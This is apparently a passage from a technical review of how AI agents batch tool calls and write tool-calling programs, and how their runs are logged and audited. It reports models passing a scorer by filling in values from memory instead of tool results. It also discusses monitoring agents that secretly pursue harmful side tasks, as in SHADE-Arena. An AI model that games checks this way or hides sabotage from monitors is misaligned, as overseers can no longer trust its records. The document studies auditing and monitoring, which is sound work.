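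On the 265 tasks for which the benchmark gives turn counts for every model, Seed and Grok averaged 28.0 turns, and the other nine main models averaged 10.7. That is 2.6 times as many turns, close to the 2.7-fold difference in tokens. The two groups made a similar total number of calls, so the derivation above would predict roughly this result.

This is still a correlation across different models, only two of which are in the group that batches little. Models also differ in how much they write before a call, how much they look up and how soon they give up, and any of these could change both the number of turns and the number of tokens. Measuring the effect of batching alone would require running Grok with larger batches, or one of the others with parallel calls switched off.

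The cost in dollars does not follow the token count either, because prices differ so much between vendors:

| Model | Tool calls per task | Turns per task | API cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 49.4 | 25.7 | \$0.45 |
| Grok-4.5 | 59.0 | 30.4 | \$0.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.7 | 9.0 | \$0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4 | 12.5 | \$1.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.5 | 11.3 | \$3.40 |

The call and turn counts cover the 265 tasks, while the costs cover the full benchmark. Grok took more than twice as many turns as GPT-5.5 and cost less than a third as much. For a developer who can choose the model, model prices can matter more than the number of calls per turn.

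### Batches that ignore dependencies

Batching also lets an agent put two calls in the same batch when the second needs the result of the first, a drawback that token counts do not measure. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark of how agents find and recover from errors, lists this as a type of planning error, along with putting independent calls in sequence. Under the one-call rule, an agent cannot execute dependent calls together, but it must run independent calls in sequence.

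*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared serial and parallel agents on ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents search a large collection of tools and then use the ones they find. The parallel agents could make several calls per turn but did not have to plan which calls depended on others. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of two attempts.

| Model | One call at a time | Parallel calls without a plan |
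|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 55.5% |

Parallel calls did not help the two Qwen models, and the larger, 32B model did much worse. GPT-4.1 did slightly better with parallel calls. These results are some evidence against batching improving results in general, but not much evidence about large batches. The baseline agents averaged at most 1.1 actions per turn, so even the "parallel" ones made mostly single calls. Part of the 32B model's drop may come from the different instructions or format rather than batching.

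The researchers' own agent first writes a plan in which it lists the tools it intends to use, states which calls need the results of others, and sorts the calls into layers. It sends all the calls in a layer together and waits for their results before starting the next layer. For the kettle, the two price checks would form the first layer and the order would form the second.

During training, the agent was rewarded for a call only if everything the call strictly depended on had succeeded on an earlier turn. When the researchers removed this and the other rewards for planning, the agent took slightly fewer turns, but its single-attempt success rate on ToolBench fell from 49.7% to 44.6%. They suggest that without the reward, the agent may have put dependent calls in the same turn, before their inputs were ready.

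The trained agent has only 4 billion parameters, but it solved 59.9% of the tasks in at least one of two attempts, more than any baseline. It needed fewer than four turns per task. Its training included other ToolBench tasks, an advantage GPT-4.1 and the plain Qwen models did not have in this experiment, so the plan itself may account for only part of the gain.

The plan gives an auditor a statement of what each call is supposed to rely on, which neither single calls nor ordinary batches provide. The lack of such statements motivated Zhao's work on drawing agent runs as graphs. But the plan records only what the agent intended. The agent could declare that the order depends on both prices and then ignore them.

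### Programs that call tools

A batch cannot pass a result from one call to the next, but a program can. In programmatic tool calling, the harness offers the tools as functions in a programming language. The model writes a script that calls them, the harness runs the script, and the model receives whatever the script prints. The kettle purchase could be a single line:

`a = price("A"); b = price("B"); order("A" if a <= b else "B")`

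The model writes this line on the first turn, before it has seen any prices, as with the batch of three. But here the model chooses only a rule for picking a shop, and the prices then determine which shop gets the order. An auditor who reads the script can be sure that the prices determined the choice, which the one-call record could not establish.

With a script, nobody looks at the prices before the order goes through. If shop B's tool returned 3.50 because of a misplaced decimal point, the script would order from B at once. An agent making one call per turn would see the price before ordering and might stop to check it. A developer can add checks to the script, but only for problems that the developer or the model anticipated.

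Programs also save turns that batches cannot. Using the ten calls from the earlier example:

| | One call per turn | Batch | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns for ten independent calls | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Turns for ten calls that each need the previous result | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| What the model sees of the results | Everything | Everything | Only what the script prints |

If the script and its output together came to 1,000 tokens, the program would take 11,000 input tokens, against 20,000 for the batch.

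*E-Bench* tests this in a second version, which gives each model the same tasks and the option of writing code that calls the tools. The average success rate across the 11 models rose from 54.6% to 63.9%, and every model improved. Turns per task fell from 14.9 to 9.9. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 68.8% to 81.1%, while its cost per task fell from \$3.40 to \$0.83.

This comparison is stronger evidence than the one between models that batch more and less, because it compares each model with itself. But it does not isolate the effect of the number of calls per turn, because code can also count, sort and filter. The largest gains were on tasks that require collecting and filtering a lot of data, and the smallest were on tasks that depend on an exact threshold or limit. The reported number of tool calls per task also fell from 60.4 to 15.9, but the benchmark counts a script as one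 call however many functions it runs. A harness that enforced the one-call rule by counting this way would allow the whole kettle script, just as mini-SWE-agent allows several shell commands in one block.

In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result for programs. They tested two models on TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software company, and on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. The models called tools directly in one condition and wrote programs limited to the same tools in another.

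| Benchmark and model | Score, direct calls | Score, programs | Tokens, direct calls | Tokens, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 945,000 | 406,000 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 465,000 | 242,000 |
| APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 397,000 | 337,000 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 328,000 | 256,000 |

Programs used fewer tokens than direct calls every time but clearly improved the score only once. Mak and colleagues think programs used fewer tokens because they kept intermediate results inside the program, since a typical program made only two tool calls. Programs also failed more often. On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of programs reported success, compared with 93.3% of direct calls. A program that stops halfway may already have changed something, so an auditor cannot assume that a failed program had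 no effect. Agents with an unrestricted command line scored higher than those using direct calls or programs, beating direct calls by 22 to 25 points on TheAgentCompany and 5 to 7 on APEX-Agents. But an unrestricted command line also allows actions that a fixed list of tools would rule out.

### Long chains and many simultaneous calls

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared programs with native tool calls in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, using 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 309 tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL, 11 of the models did at least as well with programs. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with programs. They often wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed an actual line break, and Python rejected the result. Because of this one formatting error, these three would have ranked far lower in a comparison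 that used only programs.

The researchers tested long chains on 52 tasks that required 2 to 20 calls in sequence. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8% with native calls to 96.2% with programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 80.8% to 94.2%. But of all 14 models, six improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same. With so few tasks, most of these differences are within the margin of error. Patel and colleagues report that programs' advantage grew with chain length and reached 18.8 points for chains of 12 or more calls, but the set contains only a handful of chains that long.

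Programs had a more consistent effect on speed. They took less time for 13 of the 14 models, often about half as much. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with programs because it reasoned at length before writing its script. Programs also used about 1.5 times as many input tokens on these tasks, since the instructions for writing them are long.

To test many simultaneous calls, Patel and colleagues used 32 tasks with between 7 and 48 independent calls. Most models made every call correctly with both native calls and programs, but GPT-5 scored 71.9% with native calls and 96.9% with programs. Programs used fewer tokens than native batches only above about 26 calls. At 48 calls, a program used 3,535 tokens and a native batch used 5,097.

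The researchers then tested how large a batch could be. Claude Sonnet 5 made every native call in tasks that needed up to 70. Its score fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100 because it began to leave calls out. With a program, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made 100 native calls in one turn, so the limit varies by model. An agent under the one-call rule would never reach this limit, but 72 separate calls would use 36.5 times as much input as one batch.

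### An intermediate value from the model's memory

One of the chain tasks is to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then the perimeter of a square whose sides have that length. The script that Patel and colleagues print calls the circumference tool and stores the result, but never uses it. On the next line the script calculates $2\pi \times 7$ itself and passes the answer, 43.98, to the perimeter tool. The scorer checks only which functions the script called and with what arguments, so the run counts as correct.

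Patel and colleagues say programs handled chains this way in their tests, with the model filling in the intermediate value from what it learned in training. This would be a serious problem for grounding if models did it when a real result was available, but the experiment cannot show that they do, because its tools were stand-ins that returned their own arguments. The circumference tool received a radius of 7 and returned a radius of 7, so no program could have taken the circumference from it. A model making native calls would also have had to work out the number itself. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to tasks in which later calls depend on earlier results.

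What the example does show is how little a list of calls reveals about where a value came from. Suppose the circumference tool worked and returned 43.98. Three different scripts would then produce the same calls, arguments and results:

| How the script sets the side length | Source of the value | Side length if the tool returned 50 |
|---|---|---|
| `side = circumference(radius=7)` | The tool's result | 50 |
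| `side = 2 * math.pi * 7` | The user's radius and a remembered formula | 43.98 |
| `side = 43.98` | The model's memory or mental arithmetic | 43.98 |

The six-step number check from the discussion of PEN-STACK would find 43.98 among the tool results and label it "copied" in all three cases. That label is accurate only for the first script. In the second, the number is arguably still grounded, because an auditor can trace the radius to the user and repeat the calculation. In the third, the number was in the script before any tool had returned it.

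The difference hardly matters for circles, since the formula gives the right answer anyway, but it matters for prices. A script could call both price tools, ignore their results and compare two prices from the model's training data. If those prices favoured the same shop as the tool results, the record of calls would look like a careful purchase. Patel and colleagues saw something close to this in ranking tasks, where models often named the countries with the largest populations from general knowledge, without looking up each country as the task intended.

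An auditor with the script can usually catch this by tracing each argument back to the line that set it. This is easier than judging whether an agent used a price that appears in its history, because the script shows where its values come from. An experimenter could also make the first tool return an unexpected value, as *ToolFailBench* does, and check which value reaches the second call.

The check also has to distinguish what the script received from what the model received, because a statement about a price is grounded only if the script printed that price. If the kettle script prints only "order confirmed", neither price enters the model's history. If the agent then tells the user that shop B charged 35, the figure must be a guess, even though an auditor could find it in a log of the script's inner calls.

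*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a more restricted kind of program. The model writes ordinary tool calls in one turn, but an argument can refer to the result of an earlier call. For example, "\$1" stands for the first call's result, and a longer form picks out one field of it. The software fills in the value when that result arrives. An auditor can see from the call where such an argument comes from, but the model can still write a plain value from memory instead.

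The system allows these references only if a sentence in the prompt announces them. Otherwise, the software rejects them and the model has to make dependent calls on separate turns. A destructive call may run only on a turn after the user has confirmed it. An agent could therefore chain its lookups within one turn, but could not include a cancellation that the user had not already confirmed.

In the original kettle batch, the agent wrote a maximum price of 35 before shop B had replied. A reference to shop B's result would solve this problem by taking the limit from the tool. But a reference only copies a value and does not compare two. The agent would still have named shop B before seeing either price, so it would need a second turn, or a full script, to choose a shop based on the prices.

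## Auditing several calls in one turn

An auditor can work out what an agent had seen before each action if the record shows where each turn ended, even when turns contain several calls. Ye (2026) relied on this in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, which let agents make several calls in a turn and still measured what they chose to investigate first.

### Company research in batches

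In each of Ye's 48 tasks, an agent predicts which of two public companies will have higher revenue growth in the next fiscal year. Each task is set at a past date, and the agent's tools return only company filings that were public before then. The model may still remember later events from its training data, so Ye tested whether such memories influence which company the agent looks into. Ye first asked each model, without tools, for the companies' later revenues to see which company it remembered better. The agent then did each task twice, once with the real company names and once with placeholders.

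The agent's prompt defines each response as a "decision batch" that may contain several independent calls. Ye treats these calls as simultaneous, so a batch that opens a filing from company A and then one from company B counts as looking at both, not as looking at A first.

One measure covers the first five batches that concern either company. If $x_A$ of them concern A and $x_B$ concern B, with a batch about both counted in each, the agent's preference for A is

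$$\frac{x_A - x_B}{x_A + x_B}$$

If the five batches concern A, both, both, B and A, then $x_A$ is 4, $x_B$ is 3 and the preference is 1/7, or about 0.14. A second measure applies the same formula to individual calls. A batch with three calls about A and one about B scores 0 by batches but 0.5 by calls, so an auditor with both figures can tell whether a few large batches account for an apparent preference.

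The Qwen model gave the later revenue from memory to within 5% in 49% of attempts, and the DeepSeek model did so in 84%. But neither model gave the better-remembered company a larger share of its search when it could see the real names. Qwen showed no clear shift either way. On the 20 tasks where DeepSeek remembered one company better than the other, it shifted away from that company on all four of Ye's measures, by 0.10 to 0.19. It may have searched less for what it already remembered, but a follow-up experiment that put one company's future revenue in the prompt produced only small shifts that could be due to chance. The placeholders also hid the companies poorly, since Qwen could name the company behind the text in 66% of cases and DeepSeek in 79%.

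### Limits on batches and calls

Ye allowed each agent up to 18 batches and 64 calls. If a batch would take the total above 64 calls, the harness rejects the whole batch, unlike the one-call caps that run the first call and drop the rest.

An earlier version had a limit of 24 calls, which cut off investigations that used batches. Ye kept the 26 records from that version but excluded them from the results. The averages from the final runs show why the limit was too low:

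| | Batches per run | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, real names | 13.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen, placeholders | 15.8 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek, real names | 10.1 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek, placeholders | 13.1 | 28.9 |

The agents averaged about two calls per batch. If Ye had allowed only one call per turn and kept the 18-turn limit, no agent could have made more than 18 calls, which is below the average in every row.

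An agent may also send investigation calls in the same response as its final answer. Ye keeps these calls in the log but leaves them out of the measures, because their results arrive too late to affect the answer and counting them would credit the agent for research it didn't use.

### Reasoning and order within a batch

When an agent writes its reasoning at the start of a turn and then makes several calls, the auditor gets one explanation for the whole batch and has to guess which part applies to which call. An agent that makes one call per turn can explain each call separately. Ye's records lost no explanations to batching, because Ye had switched off the models' reasoning.

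The order of calls within a batch can also matter, mainly when a call changes something. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes parallel reads as relatively safe but warns that parallel writes can cause race conditions, where the outcome depends on which call takes effect first.

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) deals with this in a simulated phone, where an agent can send a text message only if cellular service is on. If the agent switches the service on and sends the message in the same batch, the message might go through or fail, depending on timing. The test environment follows what Lu and colleagues call Murphy's Law, so whenever it detects a possible race, the race occurs.

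This lowered the scores of some larger models of the time. On tasks with these dependencies, GPT-4 scored 69.2 out of 100 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet 84.5. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger models' tendency to batch dependent calls. The scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method is still useful because it exposes a mistake that might otherwise go unnoticed. It is also deliberately harsh, since the same batch would have succeeded in a harness that ran the calls in the order written.

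*MuninAI* (2026), a framework for research groups, runs tools in parallel by default, except for eleven that its developers have marked to run one at a time. If someone adds a tool that writes data and forgets to mark it, the developers expect the next test to reveal a duplicate write or a lost update. This expectation is optimistic, because a race condition may not occur during a test unless the environment forces it.

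Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that the effects of a batch of calls could occur in a different order from the one the model wrote when the batch ran in ToolNode, a component of the agent framework LangGraph. Khan fixed this by adding a component that commits the effects in order. Without such a fix, a log that lists calls in the order the model wrote them can give an auditor the wrong sequence of events.

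Order also matters when software resumes a run after a failure. Restate's software keeps a journal of completed steps and replays it, so that only unfinished steps run again. According to the company's guide *Parallel Tool Calls*, parallel calls can run in a different order during a replay, which breaks the guarantee that a replay follows the original run. Restate therefore disables the parallel execution built into the agent toolkits it supports.

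How Restate keeps tool calls in order depends on the toolkit. With the Vercel AI SDK, developers have to turn off parallel calls at the model, which limits it to one call per turn. With four others, including those from OpenAI and LangChain, the model still requests several calls in one turn, and Restate runs them one after another, which keeps the order stable without adding turns.

Restate also suggests giving the agent one tool that performs several operations at once. In its insurance example, a single call runs eligibility, cost and fraud checks in parallel. The agent follows the one-call rule, but an auditor who logs only the model's calls would find one entry for three operations. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a method for diagnosing why search agents fail, avoids this by expanding each recorded call into its separate operations. One of the agents it examined averaged fewer operations than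 calls, because some of its calls to open web pages contained an empty list of addresses.

### A minimal log

To audit a batch, an auditor needs at least the turn number and, for each call, an identifier, the request, the start and end times, and the result. Suppose the kettle-buying agent checks both shops and orders from shop B in one turn, and the harness runs the calls in parallel. Shop B's tool also returns the number of kettles in stock, as in the earlier number-check example.

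| Turn | Call | Request | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1 | Price at shop A | 0.0 s | 0.8 s | 40 |
| 1 | c2 | Price and stock at shop B | 0.0 s | 2.1 s | 35, with 2 in stock |
| 1 | c3 | Order one kettle from shop B | 0.0 s | 1.2 s | Confirmed |

Let call $i$ have turn number $n_i$, start time $s_i$ and end time $e_i$. The agent could have used the result of call $i$ when it wrote call $j$ only if

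$$n_i < n_j$$

Call $i$ had finished before call $j$ began if

$$e_i \le s_j$$

All three calls have turn number 1, so neither price could have influenced the order. The times also show that the order went through before shop B's price arrived.

The order and the stock check overlapped, so an auditor cannot tell from the times whether the shop had two kettles before the sale or after it. To find out, the auditor would need something like a version number that increases every time the shop's database changes. *Atomix* (2026), a system for making groups of tool calls more reliable, records which resources the calls read and which effects they may have. With this information, an auditor would at least know that the order and the stock check involved the same data.

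The log also needs a row for every call that did not run. *Agentao* (2026), a harness with built-in permission checks, records its decision on each call before the call starts, and records another event when the call completes, fails or is cancelled. It gives each denied call an explicit result. In the table above, a denied order would have no start time and "denied" as its result.

An evaluator should also state what counts as a turn. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tools for finding faults in code, counts each distinct model message as a turn and each distinct call identifier as a call, even if the call failed or has no result. The software that runs its agents defines a turn differently, so the two turn counts may differ.

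Recorded times can also reveal that an agent acted on an outdated value, a problem that the one-call rule may make worse. In an example from Khan, an agent reads a travel date of 14 June and takes several seconds to prepare a booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the old one. Making one call per turn often lengthens the gap between a read and the write that depends on it, which leaves more time for such a change. Khan also tested an agent that sorts requests by priority. Its decision changed in 150 of 200 cases when it was given a current value instead of an outdated one.

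### Scoring calls and turns separately

In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) present AuditKIT, a library that gives separate scores for which calls an agent made and how it grouped them into turns. They reviewed the scoring code of eight other evaluation tools and found none that makes this distinction.

An evaluator writes a reference solution as a list of turns. For the kettle, the first turn would contain both price checks and the second would contain the order. AuditKIT computes an F1 score for the calls, which combines the share of the agent's calls that match the reference with the share of reference calls that the agent made. This score ignores turns. Two others cover the grouping:

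- Parallel recall is the share of groups in the reference that the agent issued together in one turn.
- Parallel precision is the share of the agent's batches whose matched calls all come from the same reference turn.

Applied to three versions of the purchase, the definitions give these scores:

| | One call per turn | Price checks together, then the order | All three calls together |
|---|---|---|---|
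| Call F1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel recall | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel precision | Not scored | 1 | 0 |

Parallel precision matters most to an auditor here, because a low value means the agent batched calls before it had the results they depended on. The zero for recall in the first column shows only that the agent took more turns than necessary. Arora and colleagues stress that these scores measure agreement with the reference, not success at the task. Someone must also work out which calls depend on which before computing the scores.

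On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, two Qwen2.5 models each answered 100 questions that required several independent calls to different tools. Both had a call F1 of about 0.90 and a parallel recall of about 0.84. Parallel precision was 1.00 for both, but it could hardly have been lower because each reference solution had only one turn. The test therefore provides no evidence about how often these models batch dependent calls.

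AuditKIT also distinguishes missing evidence from failure. If a trace does not record tool calls, the library leaves the affected scores blank rather than assuming the agent made none. If a server may have ignored a request to switch off parallel calls, AuditKIT records this and caps the affected scores.

### Ledgers for checking new policies

An organisation may need to check old runs against a newly written policy. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a summary can replace the full trajectory in these checks. One model reads each trajectory and writes a "ledger" of what the agent did, without knowing the later policies. Another model then checks each new policy against the ledger alone.

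They tried this on 900 trajectories from τ-bench, τ²-bench and SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. One 12-billion-parameter model wrote the ledgers and checked the policies. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the model rates a run that broke the policy as more suspicious than one that kept it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

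| What the model checked | With a narrative ledger | With the full trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Single forbidden actions, τ-bench | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| The same policies without tool names, τ-bench | 0.920 | 0.769 |
| Policies that combine several facts, SHADE-Arena | 0.777 | 0.706 |
| Sabotage by agents that operate a computer | 0.770 | 0.896 |

The ledger was significantly more accurate on four of the eight sets of policies and not significantly different on the other four. Most of the gain on policies that combine several facts came from one policy, which forbids emails to anyone the user has not mentioned. Checking eight SHADE-Arena policies one by one took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per trajectory with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 with the full trajectory. For a single policy, the ledger used slightly more tokens.

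The ledger may help mostly because it lists the actions before anyone judges them. When the model with the full trajectory first listed the relevant actions, the two methods no longer differed significantly, but the model had to repeat the listing for every policy.

Ledgers did worse when they left out evidence that a policy depended on. In the computer-use runs, much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs. On two policies about the contents of messages or unrequested actions, the ledger scored 0.127 lower than the full trajectory. In τ²-bench, where the customer can also use tools, ledgers often did not record who took an action, which led to false accusations against the agent. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep the original trajectories.

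A narrative ledger describes actions in chronological order, so it can lose the boundaries between turns, as a plain log can. The writer should include turn numbers if anyone plans to check policies about what the agent knew.

### Tests with auditors

No published experiment appears to directly measure how the number of calls per turn affects the accuracy or speed of human or model auditors. The closest studies vary how much of a trajectory auditors see or how an interface presents it.

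*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that uses a web browser. Participants in the first study used the agent's normal interface, which lists every step. They found it long-winded and missed errors. According to the log of one run, the agent had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

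The second study compared different summaries of finished runs. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements. The tasks were not evenly divided between the designs, so the gap is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A tidy sequence of single calls could falsely reassure auditors in the same way.

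The third study compared the normal interface with a new one that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps:

| | Normal interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48, and both it and the time saving could be due to chance. The increase in misplaced confidence is more worrying, although the estimate is imprecise. Evaluators who test the one-call rule should therefore measure auditors' confidence as well as their accuracy and speed.

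*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested five language models as overseers and found that showing them a record of the steps shifted their decision criterion, the threshold for deciding one way or the other. The test used only 19 compliance cases from one field and no human overseers. *LEDGER* (2026), which links an agent's claims to its evidence, illustrates its approach with two case studies.

A direct test would be hard to build from ordinary runs, because agents limited to one call per turn may make different mistakes from agents that batch calls. An experimenter could instead write pairs of trajectories with the same planted error, one with single calls and one with batches, and show each auditor only one version from each pair. The single-call version would often be longer, since the agent has more chances to explain itself, but extra text does not always help. When Nagarajan and colleagues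 gave their model the full action log as well as the ledger, its AUC on SHADE-Arena policies that combine several facts fell by 0.086.
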